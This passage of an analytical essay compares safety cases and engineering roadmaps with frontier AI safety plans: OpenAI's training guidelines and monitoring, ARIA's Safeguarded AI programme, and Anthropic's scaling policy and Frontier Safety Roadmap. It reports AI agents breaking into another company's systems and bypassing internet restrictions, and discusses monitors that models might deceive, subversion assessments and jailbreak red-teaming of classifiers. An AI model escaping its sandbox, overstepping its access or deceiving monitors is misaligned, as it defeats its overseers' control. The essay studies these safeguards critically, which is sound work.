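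The step from effort to risk is the weakest part of the argument. A developer can repeat red-team tests with more people and more time, but it cannot run a realistic experiment to measure how many would-be attackers exist or how many would give up, so it has to rely on expert judgement. If only 80% of would-be attackers gave up, expected successes without a public jailbreak would rise from about 0.06 to 0.2 a year. As with the reactor models that worried Meserve, a developer could meet its threshold by changing an assumption that a reviewer would struggle to disprove.

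### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, another of its agents bypassed restrictions on internet access and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework.

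The guidelines are more specific than that phrase suggests. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, and *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describe the main measures, but neither gives the figures an engineer would need to turn them into acceptance tests.

| Subject | What OpenAI wants developers to do | What an acceptance test would need |
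|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise tests | The rate of cheating or test recognition that blocks a run |
| Containment | Use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that hold them, and fix the gaps | How much attack a sandbox must withstand |
| Monitoring | Detect known kinds of misbehaviour, and pause a run automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time | The share of misbehaviour that the monitor must catch |
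| Approval | Let the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a run | The highest risk they may accept |

OpenAI also wants someone to write a "dissent report" on each safety case, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The team running the training must respond. This partly answers Leveson's criticism, because it assigns someone to look for danger. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause all affected runs. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

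Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, however. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he would ideally extend vetoes to the board and technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also like OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Engineers would then learn about a weakness before it caused harm.

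The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central system called Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

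The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system has made that decision. Under the rules that Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to check whether it was a false alarm. If those limits still apply, an agent could keep working for about an hour before anyone stopped it. A good safety case would explain why an hour is short enough. The requirement to link each job to a safety case ensures only that someone has approved the case, which could still be flawed, as the Nimrod's was.

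Outsiders will now examine some of the claims. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether:

- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests fail to provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
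- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a record with no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. On paper, this arrangement is better than the Nimrod's, though these assessors do not decide whether training may continue.

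OpenAI has since proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what part governments might play.

### Filling the gaps

A safety case can improve a roadmap by showing where it skips a step. Suppose an AI company's roadmap has the goal that no model escapes from its sandbox, and a milestone to install a monitor by March. To argue that the monitor will achieve the goal, the company needs a claim that connects the two, such as "the monitor will detect an escape attempt in time to stop it". Engineers then have to ask questions that the milestone alone would not have prompted: how quickly a model could escape, how many attempts the monitor would miss, and whether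 a model could learn to deceive it.

Offshore engineers could usually resolve such questions with equipment they already knew how to build. If smoke would enter the refuge too soon, they could fit better dampers. AI developers can measure how long a monitor takes to respond and how many staged escape attempts it misses, and then improve it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports OpenAI's statement that a monitor detected the September incident, which is some evidence that monitoring works. But incidents that a monitor misses may never appear in the record, and nobody yet knows how to build a monitor that a much more capable model could not deceive. Listing the Nimrod's hazards did not move the hot duct away from the fuel, and claiming in a safety case that a monitor cannot be deceived will not produce such a monitor.

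A company that cannot support a claim can still narrow the context in which it runs the model. When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it cut the models off from the internet. Engineers can implement and test a design decision like this, but they must also check every indirect route to the internet, including the kind of gap that the agent used in September.

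## Roadmaps for technology that does not exist yet

When a safety case shows that a plan depends on technology nobody knows how to build, somebody has to organise the search for a way to build it. Chip makers did this for more than twenty years with a roadmap that listed, year by year, the problems they had not yet solved.

### Chip makers list what they cannot do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip makers, produced national roadmaps during the 1990s. In 1998 it brought in its counterparts from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and together they wrote the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. They aimed to keep making chips denser and cheaper, not safer.

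The most useful part was a set of tables in which each row was a parameter, such as the width of the smallest features on a chip, and each column was a year, up to about 15 years ahead. The colour of a cell showed how close engineers were to achieving the value in it. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow that they knew of one but were not yet using it in production, and red that nobody knew of one. Red cells filled the later years of many rows, and engineers called the place where they began the "red brick wall".

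One such row concerned the thin layer of insulation that separates a transistor's switching electrode from the current it controls. For decades this layer was silicon dioxide, and each generation of chips needed it thinner. By the early 2000s it was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or a few atoms, and so much current leaked through that chips wasted power even when idle. The tables gave the target as an "equivalent oxide thickness", the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same electrical effect:

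equivalent thickness = actual thickness × 3.9/*k*

Here *k* measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field, and 3.9 is its value for silicon dioxide. A layer with a *k* of 20 can be 5 nanometres thick, which is enough to stop most of the leakage, and still be electrically equivalent to about 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide. Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator of this kind in 2007. Like NACA's stick force per g, the row set a requirement without prescribing how engineers should meet it.

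The companies that had to act on the tables helped write them. Chip makers, equipment makers and materials suppliers all sent engineers to the working groups, as did universities and research institutes. A new machine for printing circuits might take ten years to develop, so its maker had to know early on what customers would want when it was finished. Shared dates let the makers of machines, chemicals and test equipment all aim to be ready for the same generation of chips.

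The dates changed a lot. The 1994 American edition projected chips with 130-nanometre features for 2004, but companies tried to beat the published date, and the 2001 edition listed them for 2001. Other forecasts were far too optimistic. The 2001 edition projected clock rates above 28 GHz by 2016, but overheating stopped the rise in the mid-2000s, and fast processors on sale in 2016 ran at around 4 GHz. The groups revised the tables every year or two, so a wrong number usually did little harm, and anyone could see the change in the next edition.

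It is hard to say how much the roadmap sped up improvements in chips, since the companies were competing anyway. The roadmap had suited an industry with many companies on a single path. By the last edition, in 2016, only a handful of companies could afford to make the most advanced chips, and they could discuss their plans privately with suppliers. Shrinking transistors had also stopped bringing the old gains in speed, and makers of phones and data centres wanted different things from their chips. The American association withdrew to pursue its own research plans, and the engineering society IEEE started a broader successor.

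### Nanosystems: a destination without an industry

In 2007 Battelle, a research organisation that helps run several American national laboratories, and the Foresight Nanotech Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, published *Productive Nanosystems: A Technology Roadmap*. A productive nanosystem is molecular machinery that follows instructions to build other structures with atomic precision. The ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells according to the genetic code, is a natural example. The roadmap's goal was to develop engineered systems that could eventually make a much wider range of products.

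The roadmap described several routes. Engineers might use the fine tip of a scanning probe microscope to place atoms or molecules one by one, or design DNA and proteins that assemble themselves into frameworks for other parts. The roadmap set out successive stages of capability, the research problems at each stage and possible applications, and recommended that governments and research funders support the work.

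Unlike the chip makers' tables, the roadmap did not give engineers a figure to reach each year. Any such figure would have been largely a guess. A committee of the US National Research Council had concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such manufacturing might reach. There was also no industry whose companies would lose customers if they failed to reach the next stage, so the recommendations went to funders who were free to ignore them.

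American agencies later paid for some work on atomically precise manufacturing, and researchers have made great progress in designing proteins and folding DNA into shapes. But the researchers had medical and scientific reasons to do so even without the roadmap, and I know of no general-purpose productive nanosystem that resulted from it.

### Safeguarded AI: an action needs a proof

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research. Like the nanosystems roadmap, its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with a goal that no existing method could achieve, but it had money to pay people to look for one.

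*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, starts from the fact that testers can try only a finite number of questions on a model. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite range of starting conditions, and mathematical proof is the usual way to get one.

The general approach is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The world model plays the role of *D*, the domain knowledge in Jackson and Zave's scheme.

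Suppose an AI system controls the batteries on a power grid. In the programme's design, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a world model of demand, weather and equipment failures, and experts audit it.
2. They write a specification, for example that the chance of the controller causing a blackout in the next day must stay below one in a million.
3. The AI proposes a plan together with a proof that, according to the world model, the plan stays within the limit.
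4. A small program checks every step of the proof. If the proof is valid, the plan goes ahead, and if it is not, a simpler backup controller takes over.

The "gatekeeper" is the safeguard that approves or blocks plans. Nobody has to trust or understand the AI that wrote a plan, because checking a proof is routine even if finding it took enormous effort. The checking program can be simple enough for people to verify by hand. People then need to trust only the world model, the specification and the checker.

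One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To apply this specification, engineers need a world model that predicts both what will happen when the AI acts and what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

The thesis divided the work into three technical areas, each aimed at a claim that sceptics make.

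| Original area | The sceptics' claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can specify formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications |
| TA2, Machine Learning | An AI that provably met a specification could not compete | A controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and outperforms controllers without them |
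| TA3, Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | An organisation that relies on one in its daily operations |

This is a good way to organise research when the means are unknown, because each area could fail visibly. The criteria for applications were also fairly specific. Scientists had to understand the problem in principle, predictions had to hold up despite small differences in starting conditions, and an existing method had to be available for comparison. Ideally, the problem would also come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to impractical for current methods. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that, as of April 2025, nine British teams were to work on applications. One of them interviewed more than 80 people who manage pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they did.

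The last step of the plan was to persuade AI developers and governments outside the programme to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The thesis used a simple game-theory model in which they initially expected this path to take 30 years and yield about 3% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. A successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would make it rational for them to agree. These figures were assumptions, and ARIA had no authority over anyone who would have to agree.

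### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof about a world model does not guarantee the same result in the world. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees are available only for systems of symbols, such as computer programs. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain failures caused by faults in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could not show that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing.

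Biology is much harder. He argues that proving a new virus could not harm people would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. The human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and nobody can measure the state of even one person's cells well enough to start the simulation. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

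One reader of Dickson's post replied that advocates want to prove narrower claims. Proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses to make certain known pathogens would not require a model of the human body, but it would require a list of those pathogens, and the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Dickson also writes as if most advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a looser definition, which accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. They also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model, though not to Dickson directly, since their paper came out three months before his post.

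Their first response is that the world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They offer a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification for *n* steps according to the model, then it will meet it in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A grid controller that acts once a minute takes 1,440 steps a day. If ε is one in 100,000, the guarantee for one day is about 98.6%. For a year, or 525,600 steps, it is about 0.5%. The grid would probably do much better, since most errors in a model do not cause blackouts, but nobody would have proved it. To guarantee even 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in 50 million. Engineers would then have to show that the model was that accurate, which would take too long by observation alone, as Butler and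 Finelli found with flight software.

They also suggest describing people, who are especially hard to predict, by a set of possible behaviours, and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. Lift designers already do something like this when they make sure that the doors stay shut between floors whichever buttons passengers press. But the larger the set, the fewer actions the AI can prove safe. A controller that had to allow for anything people might do might be unable to act at all.

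They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, someone must be able to model the world accurately. I find this argument weak. A chess player can win without being able to predict every game, and an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to audit the AI's own understanding of the world. And if good models become available only once dangerous AI exists, they may come too late, as Dickson warns.

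Finally, they point out that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best argument, as the unwritten assumption behind the Warsaw overrun illustrates. It is a reason to write models, but it does not show that a model of human society or a human body could be good enough to support a proof.

The objection therefore seems right about viruses and public opinion, but much weaker for power grids and supply chains, where engineers already use mathematical models every day. The programme's criteria for applications excluded the hardest cases, so it was unclear how far success with a power grid would help with the AI risks that worry people most, many of which involve unpredictable humans.

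### The programme changes course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning area. According to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA had already funded up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. The call's deadline was 1 October 2025, and ARIA (2025) expected the work to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

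ARIA cancelled the selection before choosing anyone. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the specialist team was supposed to develop. After he told colleagues that he would probably not fund any of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop.

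ARIA then dropped a planned second round in the applications area for physical systems such as power grids, though the existing projects could finish. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

The second *Safeguarded AI* thesis (Ammann, May 2026) gives two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools in TA1. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. With the old machine-learning area gone, the applications area became the new TA2, and its first subject is cybersecurity.

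Much of Dickson's objection does not apply to cybersecurity. The new call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claims to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to code running on hardware. The world model for such an attack is mostly a description of a computer, which people designed and can in principle describe completely. The definition excludes tricking an employee, misconfiguring a system and tampering with a supplier's product. The agency estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost. Ammann does not present the change as a concession to critics, but the programme has moved to the kind of system for which those critics agree that proofs work.

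An earlier project by the US defence research agency DARPA also offers a precedent. Expert attackers tested vehicles with formally verified software, including a helicopter, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. The obstacle was labour, since verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA hopes that AI can do most of this work. In one large benchmark, AI models given a formal specification wrote a program and a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one verification language, but for only 27% in another.

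The work runs in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification against a stated kind of attacker. An independent red team then has a week to try to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. ARIA includes the red team because a component with a valid proof can still fail if the specification is incomplete, the attacker does something nobody listed, or an assumption is false. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

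### A failing plan or a working one?

In favour of the revision, ARIA stopped an expensive project before signing the main contract, because an assumption behind it no longer held. ARIA could stop then because it had funded the work in stages. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a similar checkpoint for the tools, a decision after 12 months on whether projects should continue. A plan for unknown technology ought to change when the planners learn something, and the chip makers changed theirs all the time.

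The evidence for the first reason is mixed. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), written from outside the programme, agrees that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. But the cancelled area also aimed to teach AI to turn people's descriptions into accurate models and specifications, where progress looks slower. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that AI translations into formal language are usually grammatical but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a translation could give people confidence in a property they never wanted. Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, accepts that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

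The cancelled area was also supposed to test whether a provably safe controller could outperform an ordinary one, and better general-purpose models do not answer that question. The same survey describes a study of AI agents handling transactions in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agents completing their tasks safely. These agents differ from the controllers ARIA had in mind, but the result suggests that the sceptics' second claim still needs an answer.

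The second reason is that ARIA no longer expects its original plan to happen in time. The plan was to make powerful AI safer by persuading everyone to put it behind gatekeepers. Better engineering would probably not have been enough, because AI companies had not committed to ARIA's roadmap and set their own dated goals. Chip makers had followed their roadmap because they helped write it and would lose business if they fell behind. Verified software can usefully limit the damage a hostile AI does, but it does not make the AI itself any safer. Hatfield-Dodds made this criticism of verified tools in general, saying that he liked them but that they were no substitute for work on AI safety.

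ARIA also never said in advance what would make it change course. The first thesis did not state how capable general-purpose models would have to become before the specialist team was unnecessary, and Dalrymple says the decision came out of a conversation. The decision may well have been right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether it was a planned response to new evidence or a retreat that was justified afterwards. Changes to the chip forecasts were easier to check, because anyone could compare the new table with the old one when a forecast slipped.

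The revised programme gives engineers clearer guidance than the original did, because a team knows what it has to prove, who will attack the result and when. But there is now less of a plan for putting powerful AI behind gatekeepers than there was in 2024. The programme ends in late 2027, and the red team's reports may be its most informative product. If the attackers succeed mostly by bypassing the proofs, through a missing line in a specification or a false assumption about the hardware, that will show that the difficulty Dickson described arises even inside computers, where modelling the world should be easiest.

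## Safety plans of AI companies

The companies whose cooperation ARIA's original plan needed have their own safety plans. Most of these plans rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a system reaches a stated capability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

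### If-then commitments

A company usually starts by describing how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold at the capability the model would need to do this. It tests its models for that capability and adds safeguards when a model approaches the threshold. Some safeguards prevent misuse of the model, and others prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many companies also say what they will do if the safeguards are not ready in time. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

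A company that promises to apply safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold does not have to predict when that will happen. But engineers can act on the promise only if they have a test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold and a description of the safeguards specific enough to build from.

Anthropic had trouble determining whether its models had reached one of the thresholds in its safety policy. The threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. In announcing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, however. The company supported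 a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Under its policy, Anthropic had activated the safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, though nobody could say whether a model had reached the threshold.

### Two levels of one policy

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood more capable models better. This allows a rare comparison between a specific plan and an abstract one from the same company and policy.

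Much of what outsiders know about how staff responded comes from Holden Karnofsky. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. He knows the policy from the inside, but he is also explaining a change he argued for.

The ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to make it hard for people to use jailbreaks to get dangerous help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky believes the researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy, and that Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks.

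Karnofsky gives even more weight to coordination. Anthropic had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure that other companies selling access to Claude used them too. These jobs belonged to different departments with other priorities. Because the policy stated a goal that everyone knew the leadership supported, the official responsible for it could ask each department to do its part. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. He recalls that afterward, people who proposed a change to the classifiers often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain it in the next report.

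The security half of ASL-3 also led to work, but staff disagreed about what it required. Karnofsky writes that some thought it required preventing even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes the company probably met this lower standard without its most prominent new control, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

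The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how the company settled whether its security standard covered sophisticated insiders. Until 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then excluded all sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it activated ASL-3. It argued that large numbers of novices were more likely to get dangerous help through a widely shared jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft. The argument is reasonable, but an engineer who had read the standard as requiring defences against other sophisticated insiders would have learned only at the end that it did not.

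Karnofsky also worries that the emphasis on model weights drew effort away from many small, dull security improvements. A clear target can get people to work on something that isn't the best use of their effort.

ASL-4 led to much less. People at Anthropic generally understood that it would mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky calls its goals "daunting and abstract", and says the company could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security a little at a time and hope it would not need ASL-4 soon. The research institute RAND had judged the highest security level it had defined, meant to stop the most capable attackers, "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach, within about two years, the protection the policy implied, except by pausing AI development or restricting it almost as severely.

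He thinks this also distorted the company's judgement of its own models. The policy would require Anthropic to slow down or stop if it announced that a model had crossed the next threshold, so there was great pressure to conclude that the model had not. He says he felt this pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Meserve feared something similar when he opposed turning the NRC's core damage frequency into a limit.

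ASL-4 was vague, but it was also much harder and further away than ASL-3, so this comparison is only limited evidence that detail makes a roadmap work. Specifying ASL-4 fully might only have made it clearer that Anthropic couldn't meet it. The company says that it could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. ASL-3 also shows that people can do a lot of useful work under a requirement they interpret differently, as long as part of it is clear enough to start on.

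### From conditions to goals

Karnofsky concluded that a company should set goals that are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, with the last meaning still worth pursuing if circumstances changed. Resistance to jailbreaks was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. Protecting weights from the strongest states was not achievable soon. He is unsure whether protecting weights against weaker attackers was robustly beneficial, because the same effort could have improved security more broadly. He compares the change to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

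Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, follows this approach. It dropped the implied promise that Anthropic would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

The gap between the two lists is largest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive, and security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic itself promises security research, monitoring, better tests and published reports. These steps are useful,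 but Anthropic does not claim that they would be enough together, so in van Lamsweerde's terms they are sub-goals without an AND-refinement.

Anthropic has also had difficulty defining when AI has automated research. Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years of such progress in one would be worth

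9 × 9 = 81

times as much. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One revision dealt with the possibility that AI speeds up research while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. That would not count.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If every competitor with such a model can show that it has catastrophic risk under control, Anthropic promises to match their safety or delay until it can. Anthropic does not promise to do either if a close competitor has weak safeguards.

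### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The new policy requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated, nonbinding goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress, publishes changes and keeps the old wording in an archive, *Previous goals* (2026). It expects the goals to change but says it will try to avoid weakening a goal "because we simply can't execute". As of 24 November, its log of changes had no entries after 19 October.

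| Goal | Measure | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin ambitious security research | Select and start one to three projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Mock secure research environment, first phase | A list of the components needed, with early estimates of cost and time | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
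| Sign model outputs to show which weights produced them | A prototype | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Principles for data retention | An internal report, then a new goal or a statement that there would be none | 1 April 2026 for the report | Report finished on 29 March; Anthropic dropped the subject from the roadmap on 5 May |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Publish ambitious proposals | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted it as met on 8 July |
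| Uphold Claude's constitution | Several, mostly without numbers | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming | Findings more substantial than those of outside participants | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Effective investigations with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | Central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
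| Better security across the company | A "strong majority" of a list of improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added two areas in October |
| Proposal on outside evaluators working inside AI companies | Publish it | 15 December 2026 | Open; added in October |
| Policy on the pace of AI development | Publish a proposal, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open; added in October |

The red-teaming goal has the clearest result. Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for jailbreaks that bypass its classifiers, and it wanted an internal method that would find more than all of them together. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the bounty programme, against three generations of classifiers protecting against biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties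 had taken weeks or months.

The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same eight questions, but such a one-sided result is unlikely to be luck. The larger uncertainty is how Anthropic scored the entries, since it has promised a fuller account but had not published one when it announced the result. The goal also measures how well the system finds jailbreaks but not whether Anthropic fixes them, and finding them protects people only if it does. Beating bounty hunters also does not show that the system can match a team working for a state, which was one reason for setting the goal.

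Anthropic's mock research environment is an example of a milestone postponed for a defensible reason. The company wanted to learn what its work would be like under extreme security, on networks isolated from the outside world. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed the first phase to September so that the same people could work on the broader security goal. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes, measured how much they slowed down the work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The delay lasted four and a half months, but the project, unlike most milestones, seems to have changed the company's plans.

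Anthropic promises many customers that it will not keep their data, which makes misuse harder to spot. As with "finish the brake study by June", Anthropic could meet its data retention goal by finishing a study. It had to write a report on the problem and then decide whether to set another goal. It did both on time, so it counts the goal as completed. It decided not to set a new goal because, it said, a major project was already under way and did not need a public deadline. That may be true, but nobody can use the roadmap to check whether the project succeeds.

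The alignment goal was the only one that Anthropic retired without claiming to have met it. The company had planned to maintain an up-to-date public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave, to check training data against the constitution, and to assess whether models followed its spirit. Anthropic also planned to "thoroughly red-team" its own arguments that the models were aligned, which would probably involve testing its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

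Anthropic reports that it did much of this, but less red-teaming than it had intended. It stopped routine checks of the training data because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. The data may have been fine, or the checks may have been unable to detect its flaws. Anthropic could have tried to find out which by planting faulty examples in a sample and counting how many the checks caught. It says it retired the goal so that it could consider which goals would help alignment most.

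The latest version of Anthropic's roadmap (2026) has no dated goal for alignment, although alignment is one of its four subjects. According to the same document, AI might fully automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027.

### Did a measurable test help?

Anthropic had closed seven goals by October. Five had a fairly clear test, and Anthropic says it met all five, although one was late. The other two had no clear test. It says it met the one on policy proposals, where "ambitious" is a matter of opinion, and retired the one on the constitution, which was the only goal of the seven it gave up.

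This is weak evidence, because if one of the seven goals failed at random, it would be one of the two vaguer ones 29% of the time. Goals with clear tests also tend to be easier to meet. Anthropic had said in advance that it was highly confident it would start the security projects and write the data report, and it is easy to check whether a report has been written.

The red-teaming and constitution goals make a fairer comparison, because Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the first and in parts of the second. The red-teaming goal, which set a measurable contest, succeeded early, while the constitution goal, which used words such as "thoroughly" and "systematic", did not. But researchers can count jailbreaks, whereas they have no agreed way to measure alignment. The constitution goal may have failed because alignment is the harder problem, which may also be why the goal lacked a test.

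Self-grading adds another doubt, especially for vague goals, which a company can more easily declare met. It counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour that it did not do this with the constitution. Precise wording also lets readers see when a commitment changes. Anthropic had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed this to 90 days after using or releasing a model trained on the new text, so the 90 days could start later. Anthropic kept the 90-day promise when it retired the rest of the goal.

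None of this shows what Anthropic would have done without a roadmap. Karnofsky expects goals to work because missing them would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. Most of the goals so far have required staff time, and none has required Anthropic to delay a profitable model. The record therefore doesn't show whether embarrassment would be enough when safety and sales conflict.

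### The critics

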